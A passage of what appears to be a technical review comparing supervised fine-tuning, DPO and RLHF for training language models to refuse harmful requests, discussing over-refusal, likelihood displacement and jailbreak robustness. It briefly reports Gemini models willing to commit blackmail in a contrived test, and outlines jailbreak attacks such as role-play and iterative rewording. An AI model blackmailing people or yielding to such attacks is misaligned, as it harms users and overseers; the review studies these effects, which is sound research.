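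The lower acceptance rates came with few false refusals. At the low temperature, no model refused more than 2.2% of the harmless instructions in any of the three instruction-following tests. However, these tests were easy because they used ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

PPO and DPO also differed in how they refused. On DataAdvisor, PPO fulfilled the fewest harmful requests, but the judge rated only 22% of its answers at least as constructive as the reference answer, compared with 56% for DPO. DPO's answers tended to be longer, which helped here but made them less concise on ordinary instructions. The constructiveness scores should be treated with some caution because the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also wrote the first drafts of the reference answers.

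The safety training had little measurable effect on diversity. On familiar instructions at a temperature of 1, the combined diversity score was 0.47 for both SFT and DPO and 0.48 for PPO. This score averages measures of wording, meaning and logic, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. On Sentence-BERT diversity alone, every preference method except ORPO scored below SFT, consistent with Kirk and colleagues' earlier finding.

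### The missing SFT model

The SFT model had no safety data, so it differed from the other models in both data and training method. Janiak and colleagues defend this design as a way to isolate what safety preferences add during alignment. The results show that adding safety comparisons makes a model much safer. But nobody trained a model on the same safe answers with SFT alone, so the results can't show that those answers would have improved safety less as demonstrations.

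ORPO is the most informative case because it used the same safety data as PPO and DPO but kept an imitation term, the SFT loss on each safe answer. It still fulfilled half of the DataAdvisor requests. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the imitation term may be responsible, and they reported in an earlier version of the paper that they saw no safety benefit from it.

That explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. KTO has no imitation term, yet it also generalized much worse than PPO or DPO. ORPO also lacks DPO's reference model, which holds the trained model near its starting point, and the researchers trained ORPO with a learning rate eight times as high. To isolate the effect of the imitation term, they would have needed to train the same model with and without it.

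The ranking also changed when they repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen2, at a temperature of 1:

| Training (Qwen2) | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 60.3% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 10.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 1.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

(The published table lists 60.3% as a false refusal rate and gives 0.4% for SFT on BeaverTails. The two figures appear to have changed places, since the safety gap reported elsewhere in the paper fits only the order shown here.)

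With LLaMA at the same temperature, the DPO model fulfilled 2% of the DataAdvisor requests. The DPO version of Qwen2 fulfilled 42%, and KTO was clearly the safest method for that model. The safety results therefore differ between the two models, although Janiak and colleagues describe the trade-offs as consistent. All three preference methods were safer than SFT on both models, so the benefit of adding safety comparisons is much better established than the ranking of the methods. The Qwen2 experiment did not include PPO.

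### Reinforcement learning against imitation on the same prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, came closer to a fair test. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, and gave it a light round of SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning. From there they trained it further in several ways, with the same prompts and about the same amount of computation:

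- **SFT** imitated eight answers to each prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.
- **DPO** learned from pairs made by ranking eight answers. This version adds an SFT loss on the preferred answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** used GRPO on the model's own answers, eight per prompt. The researchers ran it both with and without written reasoning.

For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation service, which rates a text from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If s is the highest of these ratings, the reward is:

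r = 1 if s < 0.1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

For harmless prompts, a general reward model scored how well the answer did what the user asked. Human comparisons played no direct part in the safety half of the training, so the experiment tests reinforcement learning more than it tests preferences.

The researchers tested the models on 400 harmful requests, each disguised by four kinds of attack, and on harmless requests that sound harmful. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best combination of safety and compliance with harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better overall than SFT with reasoning. In one attack, another language model keeps rewording the request to try to get a harmful answer. The reinforcement learning model with reasoning resisted 94% of these attempts and the SFT model resisted 73%, counting only answers in which the reasoning ended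 properly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the kinds of prompt it was trained on. Other training settings for SFT and DPO didn't solve the problem. But the quality of the demonstrations may also have contributed. In the first, light round of SFT, they deliberately accepted answers that weren't perfectly safe, because they wanted the model to learn how to reason. If DeepSeek-R1's answers in the second round also included unsafe ones, SFT would have taught the model to copy them, while the reward would have discouraged unsafe answers directly.

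Karouzos and colleagues' safety test supports this possibility. When the teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests, SFT did carry safe behavior over to another kind of harm, so a fair test of safe examples needs examples that are actually safe.

### The cost of refusing too much

The moderation reward has a weakness, because it gives any harmless text the full score of 1. If a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a bare refusal, a blank reply and a remark about how sweet cocktails are would all get that score. In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model only on harmful prompts. The reward soon stopped rising, the answers became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well, which nothing in the training penalized.

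Adding harmless prompts, with a reward for helpful answers, prevented much of the over-refusal. So did adding harmless prompts that sound harmful, and this didn't make the model less safe. Bai and colleagues had earlier used more helpfulness prompts to counter over-refusal in Anthropic's models. Both groups changed the mix of prompts without changing the algorithm.

Over-refusal complicates any comparison of methods, because a model can seem safer just by refusing more of everything. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues trained each method on five mixtures, from 10% to 90% harmful prompts, and plotted safety against compliance. A method is better if it refuses fewer harmless requests at the same level of safety. Increasing the share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer but less compliant, so a developer could adjust the mixture to choose a balance between the two.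 For SFT and DPO, the mixture had little effect on safety.

Janiak and colleagues report only one version of each method, so their results can't show such a curve. They kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply beyond that. With a looser limit, PPO might have looked even safer but been less useful.

How much over-refusal is acceptable depends partly on how common harmful requests are. In Janiak and colleagues' LLaMA results on familiar prompts, switching from SFT to DPO lowers the false acceptance rate from 17.4% to 1.9% and raises the false refusal rate from 1.1% to 1.4%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the switch prevents about 16 harmful answers and refuses about 30 more harmless requests. That is worthwhile if the harmful answers explain how to poison someone, but doubtful if they are only rude.

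The initial SFT stage also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve later. When Kim and colleagues roughly tripled the learning rate and doubled the number of training passes in that stage, the model reasoned more confidently but explored less. The heavier imitation had removed variety that reinforcement learning needed, so the final models offered a narrower and worse range of trade-offs.

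### Did DPO make refusals more precise in Hausa?

A study of Hausa, a West African language, seems to show that SFT made a model refuse harmless prompts too often and that DPO corrected this. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples into Hausa, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the safe answers, then applied DPO. They tested the models on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and used Google's Gemini to judge the responses.

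Every model, including the original, refused 100% of the harmful prompts. The other results differed:

| Model | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT on 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.02 |
| SFT on all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
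| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model to refuse in fluent Hausa and DPO taught it when to refuse. DPO achieved the large fall from 40.5% to 11% without letting through any harmful answers. But the original model had the same pattern of scores before it had learned anything about safety in Hausa. It was scored as refusing every harmful request because it could hardly write the language and the judge counted any harmless output as a refusal.

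The sample answers suggest that DPO mostly undid the SFT. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model rambled about the shop. The model trained with SFT on the corrected examples told the user not to steal them. After DPO, the model rambled about the shop again. When a user asked what *dahu* is (a Hausa food made from millet), the original model and both DPO models drifted into Chinese. A model like this rarely refuses or answers a harmless request. Helpfulness scores were nearly identical before training and after DPO, which fits this reading better than the idea that DPO made refusals more precise.

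The figures are also inconsistent with each other. The judge rated each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and partly helpful answers counted half. If 11% of the answers were refusals, the helpfulness score would be at least 44.5%, even if all the others were only partly helpful, but the paper reports 25.5%. The other rows have the same inconsistency, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

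SFT only on prompts about harm led the model to refuse ordinary questions, such as one about who rules the city of Kano, just as reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Adding 7,000 uncorrected examples reduced false refusals and improved the model's Hausa, but made no difference after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the added pairs often contained two safe answers of different quality. A model can learn Hausa through SFT from any good answer, but it learns little about safety through DPO when both answers are safe.

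### Does SFT already do most of the work?

The strongest evidence for demonstrations comes from a commercial system. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update from 2026, Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained them on Gemini's own SFT data. The researchers then compared these SFT-only models with the released ones, which had gone through the rest of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

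The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, moral dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones on nearly all of these tests, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety behavior comes from pretraining and SFT combined.

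This test on Gemini is more realistic than training a 7-billion-parameter model on a public dataset, and it uses the right baseline, an SFT model trained on the developer's full set of demonstrations. It shows that safe refusals don't require reinforcement learning. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and warn that later versions may differ.

The published comparison doesn't show that preferences are a weak source of safety in general. Google's reinforcement learning may have had little to do with safety, or may have taught it poorly, as one reader suggested in reply to the post. The later stages could also have mattered in situations the tests didn't cover. The comparison also leaves out the models before SFT, so it can't show how much of the safety came from SFT and how much from pretraining.

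Another difficulty is that demonstrations can carry the effects of another model's reinforcement learning. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from the same team at Google DeepMind, looks at odd habits of Gemini models, including doubting that the year is really 2026 and being willing to commit blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open model Olmo 3, changing only which model had written the answers. The new model showed both habits when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when trained on the answers from Olmo's own SFT data.

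For about 7% of the prompts, Gemini's answers were suspicious because they mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts left the doubts about the year almost unchanged, but replacing those answers with Olmo's removed the doubts. The replacements gave the model something else to imitate, whereas after the deletion it still generalized from the rest of Gemini's answers.

Google DeepMind concludes that if developers can train a good behavior into one model, for example with reinforcement learning, they can pass it on to later models through SFT. An SFT-only Gemini may therefore owe some of its safety to the preferences or rewards used to train the model that wrote its demonstrations, which is compatible with the finding that SFT is enough for a new model.

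### When do preferences change a model's values?

Preference training can have little effect because the two answers in each pair are alike in the respect that matters. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found this in *Value Drifts* for opinions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with SFT, then with preference training. During training, they asked each model 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

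SFT changed these stances early and often strongly. On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 points within the first 9% of training. The same base model became 15 points more supportive when trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Both shifts matched the leanings of the training data, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive.

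Preference training on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is fair for most topics but not for climate change, where PPO with UltraFeedback raised support by 20 points and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised it by 27. Most of the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually took the same position and differed in style or length.

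To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO still changed almost nothing. They attribute this to PPO's KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

The study measures opinions, not refusals, but the same reasoning applies to harm. Janiak and colleagues used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and their preference-trained models became much safer. The pairs that Lemofouet and colleagues added often had two safe answers and did not help DPO. PPO fits the pattern less well. It barely changed opinions even when the paired answers were sharply opposed, yet it nearly eliminated harmful answers on DataAdvisor. The strength of the penalty and the quality of the reward model could explain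 the difference, but neither study varied both.

### Does the safety last?

A model that refuses reliably at release may stop doing so after further training, even on harmless data. Many companies fine-tune released models for their own tasks, so this affects how safe the models are in use. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning models that already had safety training, on tasks in school mathematics, engineering, cybersecurity and legal reasoning. It then tested the fine-tuned models with five well-known tricks for getting harmful answers, such as asking the model to play a character without rules.

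The comparison included SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, and two less familiar methods. Conditional fine-tuning marks training examples with a label such as "safe" and uses the label again when the model answers. Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, so that the model links the behavior to the request.

The choice of method made little difference to safety with up to 50,000 tokens of mathematics training, but it mattered from about 200,000 tokens. SFT made Llama 3.1 8B steadily easier to trick, and DPO had nearly the same effect. ORPO preserved safety best. After 800,000 tokens, the tricks worked 8.7% of the time on the ORPO model and 9.3% of the time on the inoculated model. However, the inoculated model answered 73.5% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the ORPO model, so part of ORPO's safety may come from having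 learned less of the new task.

Vennemeyer and colleagues say that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across subjects, but their averages over all training lengths don't support this:

| Method | Tricks that worked after mathematics training | Range over the other three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5–11.9% |
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9–12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9–12.3% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8–12.3% |
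| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 11.2–12.4% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0–12.0% |

On mathematics, SFT had the second-lowest average and SFT with a KL penalty had the highest. On the other subjects, the methods scored within two points of one another, with overlapping margins of error of nearly two points. The differences at large training lengths may be real, but the evidence for them comes mainly from one subject.

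The researchers describe the data as fixed across methods, but DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe answers, as the rejected half of their pairs, while SFT trained only on the good answers. This makes it more striking that DPO's safety eroded about as fast as SFT's. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's imitation term anchors the model while the comparison term separates safe answers from unsafe ones. In Janiak and colleagues' study, the same imitation term was the suspected reason for ORPO's poor safety. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Janiak's concerns teaching a model to refuse and Vennemeyer's concerns keeping it from forgetting, but together they make it hard to blame imitation itself.

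## Does DPO fall between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF?

DPO falls between SFT and RLHF as a method, but often not in its results. Like RLHF, it learns from comparisons, and like SFT, it learns from a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. It has matched RLHF on news summaries, beaten it on one set of harmful requests, and done worse than plain SFT on programming and mathematics. Its results depend heavily on which pairs of answers it learns from.

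### From the RLHF solution to a loss

RLHF starts from a reward and searches for the model that maximizes it. Rafailov and colleagues worked in the other direction and asked which reward a given model would be the ideal solution for. The ideal RLHF model is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

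Z(x) can't be computed in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two rewards, and β·log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The final step is to replace π* with the model in training, π_θ, and put this gap into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

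DPO trains one model to be both the language model and the reward model. Its implicit reward is β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is positive when the model assigns the answer a higher probability than the frozen reference model does. Computing the loss on a pair of answers takes four log-probabilities, two from the model and two from the reference.

The reference model is normally the SFT model that generated the answers in the pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such model, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used it as the reference.

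### One update on one pair

Let r̂_w and r̂_l be the implicit rewards of the winning and losing answers. The gradient of the loss is:

∇L_DPO = −β·σ(r̂_l − r̂_w)·[∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term in the brackets gives an ordinary SFT step on the winning answer and the second gives a reversed SFT step on the losing answer. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) controls the size of both steps. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. It approaches 1 when the model ranks the losing answer far above the winning one, and 0 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor the model's text could degenerate.

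In the invented example of the user who wants a colleague to feel worthless, the SFT model writes the cruel message 60% of the time, a bare refusal 30% and the firm draft 10%. A labeler prefers the firm draft to the bare refusal. If each reply has its own raw score and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, the bracket equals +1 for the firm draft, −1 for the bare refusal and 0 for the cruel message. With β = 0.1 and a step size of 10, the firm draft's raw score rises by 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the bare refusal's falls by 0.5. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.64.

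The table compares this with an SFT step on the firm draft and an average RLHF step that uses the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The step sizes are arbitrary, so only the directions are comparable.

| Reply | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the cruel message | 60% | 52% | 63% | 49% |
| Bare refusal | 30% | 30% | 19% | 38% |
| Declines, drafts a firm message | 10% | 18% | 17% | 13% |

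DPO makes the cruel message more likely, while SFT and RLHF make it less likely. The DPO pair doesn't include the cruel message, so its raw score stays the same, and it gains part of the probability that the bare refusal loses. SFT lowers the raw scores of the two replies it isn't trained on, and the cruel message's score falls most because that message was the likeliest. RLHF samples the cruel message often and gives it a low reward. More DPO steps on the same pair would eventually make the cruel message less likely too, as the firm draft's score kept rising, but training on a pair that included the cruel message would do so much faster.

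Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example of this weakness in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives the first and second answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, for any positive a. A model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has zero loss. RLHF's KL penalty would rule that model out, because it covers everything the model writes. The DPO loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two answers in each pair.

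This example shows only what the loss allows, and training may not produce that result. A model that starts with zero probability on the third answer has no obvious way to reach 90%. But the example does explain how DPO can differ from RLHF, even though Swamy and colleagues proved that the two agree under ideal conditions. That agreement requires comparisons that cover the answers that matter, and a fixed dataset covers very few of them.

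### How can the preferred answer become less likely?

In the three-reply example, the winning answer gained probability. In a real network, answers share parameters, so DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Suppose the log-probability of the winning answer falls from −40 to −45 and that of the losing answer falls from −40 to −60. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1.5 and DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, even though the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the winning answer.

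Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that mean the same as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to answers with a very different meaning.

In their simplest experiment, they trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or conflicting examples, but long answers and conflicting examples can't explain it here.

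This happens because the two answers are similar. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing an internal vector for the text so far with a vector for that word. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is the winner and "Never" the loser, the difference is +0.5, which points toward "Yes". Moving the internal vector by that amount changes the raw score of "Yes" by +0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most, and "No" becomes less probable unless "Yes" started out less than a quarter as likely as "Never". Real models have thousands of dimensions and training also changes the word vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of term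 governs the result.

For longer answers, they derive a score that predicts displacement. Let a be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the preferred answer and b the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is:

CHES = ⟨a, b⟩ − ‖a‖²

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with different CHES scores. The probability of preferred answers always fell more for groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these falls, although earlier work had suggested it as a warning sign.

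#### Refusals that turn into compliance

Displacement matters most for safety. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and the researchers preferred refusals to compliance. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO pushed down one refusal in favor of another very similar one. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new requests were similar.

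The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Unfamiliar data can't explain it either, because the models had written the answers themselves. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and made the models refuse more. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

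Displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred answers less likely, may help explain two results on harmlessness. In the Hausa study by Lemofouet and colleagues, many preference pairs contained two safe answers, and DPO seemed to undo what SFT had taught. In Karouzos and colleagues' safety test, DPO removed much of the safe behavior that OLMo had learned by imitation, while ORPO, which includes an SFT loss, did not. Neither team measured whether the preferred answers had become less likely, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

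A model can also reach a good reward margin without changing its behavior. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the model ranked essentially every training pair correctly, with a reward margin of 1.0, but its answers stayed the same. This can happen because any particular 100-token answer already has a tiny probability, perhaps e^−150. Making a rejected answer far less likely still can satisfy the loss, even though the model was never going to write that exact text.

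Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, so displacement is probably often benign. It is most dangerous when a small change in meaning, such as from refusing to complying, determines whether the answer is acceptable.

### What did the early comparisons find?

The original DPO paper reported that DPO did as well as PPO or better. On Reddit summaries, DPO ranked above both PPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. In a separate check, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time and the SFT model's to PPO's 43% of the time.

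Rafailov and colleagues also fine-tuned the SFT model on the winning summaries alone, but it did not improve significantly. DPO used the same winning summaries together with the losing ones and did much better, which suggests that the losing summaries carry information.

They then tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles. DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26% when both always chose the most probable next token. The generalization gap was 25 points for DPO and 31 for PPO, even though PPO had used additional Reddit prompts. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO. They didn't report an SFT score on news, so we can't tell from this test whether either method generalized better than SFT.

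PPO may have been a weak baseline for DPO in 2023. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model for dialogue and couldn't find settings that made it better than its base model. Xu and colleagues later showed how much PPO depends on tuning. On introductory programming problems, their SFT model solved 38.6% within five attempts, and a basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. After they normalized the reward signal, used much larger batches and gradually updated the reference model toward the trained one, PPO reached 44.4%.

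With PPO tuned in this way, the ranking reversed. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and measured the share of safe answers with the dataset's own evaluation model:

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% |
| The same, plus SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% |
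| As above, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% |

DPO's results moved from close to SFT's to close to PPO's without any change to the algorithm. An extra round of SFT helped because the general SFT model rarely produced answers like those in the preference pairs. Removing pairs in which both answers had the same safety label helped further, which fits the later finding that similar answers cause displacement. However, dropping the pairs of safe answers made the model much less helpful, whereas PPO scored well on both safety and helpfulness.

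The paper's main results also list an SFT model with 52.1% safe answers, apparently the one trained on SafeRLHF's safe answers. If so, it partly makes up for the lack of an SFT model trained on safety data in Janiak and colleagues' comparison. Imitating the safe answers added about 10 points, and preference training added another 20 to 47, depending on the method and the preference pairs.

DPO's worst result was on programming contests. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect programs, then let it submit ten programs per problem from 1,000 samples. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. Displacement may have contributed here too, since a correct and an incorrect program can be nearly identical, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

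Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the broadest of the early comparisons. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, and trained it with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets. These are the averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, on which the SFT model scored 56.8:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
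|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

On the top three datasets, DPO fell between SFT and PPO but closer to PPO, with 78% to 91% of PPO's gain over SFT. PPO's average lead over DPO was 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

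PPO also led on safety by an average of 2.3 points, but that lead came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where volunteers compare chatbots and seem to favor fewer refusals. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged slightly below DPO. PPO's overall lead is therefore mostly due to its smaller response to one set of harmful preferences.

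### Does DPO generalize better than SFT on the same answers?

The most direct test of DPO against SFT uses the same preferred answers for both. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metis-SPECS* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. They built about 9,000 pairs of correct answers. Only the preferred answer in each pair had the required layout, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, while DPO trained it on both answers in each pair.

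The out-of-distribution test used new names for the tags in the instructions. SFT learned the original layout faster than DPO but did poorly with the new names, where DPO did better. DPO with an added SFT loss generalized best.

They summarize the results with a "generalization factor". If G_in and G_out are the model's gains over the untrained model on familiar and unfamiliar formats, the factor is:

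Γ = 5·G_in·G_out/(4·G_in + G_out)

Gains of 20 on both formats give a factor of 20, while gains of 30 on the familiar format and 10 on the out-of-distribution one give only 11.5, although the average is the same. The formula is designed to favor out-of-distribution performance, so a method that learns the familiar format quickly but transfers poorly gets a low factor.

The result supports DPO, but for a very narrow kind of generalization, following an instruction to use different tags. This is similar to Lin and colleagues' Sokoban test, where varying the names in the training prompts largely fixed SFT's failure. Chen and colleagues' demonstrations always used the same tags, and varying them might have helped SFT here too. DPO may also have done better partly because it changed the model less, so the model kept more of its original ability to follow instructions. Both methods had equal numbers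 of prompts and preferred answers, but DPO also had the rejected answers and used over twice as much computation.

Chen and colleagues then applied GRPO to both kinds of model. Starting from DPO with the SFT loss gave an average of 50.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.7% when starting from SFT. They also report that their model explored more, as measured by the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The difference was small, 1.96 against 1.93 in the largest sample, so it is weak evidence about the diversity of whole answers.

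*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that SFT did better than DPO on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.8% and an online method related to GRPO 58.0%. The study also ran 20 variants of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. The rankings depend on model size, since at half a billion parameters the online method fell slightly behind the best offline ones. The spread between methods shrank from 19 points on GSM8K to half a point on three general reasoning tests, so the differences did not carry over to other kinds of problem.

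A small experiment on harmlessness also favored SFT, but it is weak evidence. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on Anthropic's comparisons. The SFT model gave harmless answers to 48% of 50 harmful prompts and the DPO model to 36%, a difference of six answers. SFT also made two passes through the data and updated every parameter, while DPO made one pass and updated only a small set of added parameters.

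### Does DPO improve with fresh answers?

DPO does not require fixed data, since its loss also works on pairs of new answers from the current model, as in Swamy and colleagues' online version. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a range between fixed data and fully online training. A copy of the model writes the answers, and the developer updates the copy every s training steps. Training is fully online at s = 1 and approaches ordinary DPO as s grows.

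DPO usually improves when it is trained on fresh answers. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, DPO gave 86.7% safe answers after one round of new answers and 99.7% after a second. That matched PPO on safety, but DPO was still less helpful. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found the same benefit for image generators. Online DPO had a higher win rate over the original model than offline DPO on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. Both results agree with Swamy and colleagues' finding for Reddit summaries.

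But on programming contest problems, repeated rounds of DPO on new answers raised its score only from zero to 3.2%. That was still far below SFT's 15.2%, even though running the programs gave almost perfect labels.

Online training can also protect against drift when the KL penalty is weak. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested whether a model that adjusts sound settings would keep to a required output format on unfamiliar requests. DPO failed at low values of β, while GRPO produced the correct format every time, even with β at zero. The comparison somewhat favors GRPO, because its reward explicitly penalized any formatting error, while DPO could learn about such errors only if they appeared in its preference pairs.

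When DPO uses a reward model to label the current model's answers, it differs from RLHF mainly in the update formula. The gains from this change suggest that much of the difference between ordinary DPO and RLHF comes from the data, though the programming result shows that the formula can matter too.

### Where does DPO land on each outcome?

The earlier studies that included all three methods put DPO in a different place on each outcome:

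| Test | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on news after training on Reddit (Karouzos and colleagues, Llama) | 36% | 58% | 60% (PPO), 59% (GRPO) |
| Diversity of meaning among summaries of one article (same study) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 (PPO), 0.35 (GRPO) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, BeaverTails (Janiak and colleagues, LLaMA) | 58% | 13% | 18% (PPO) |

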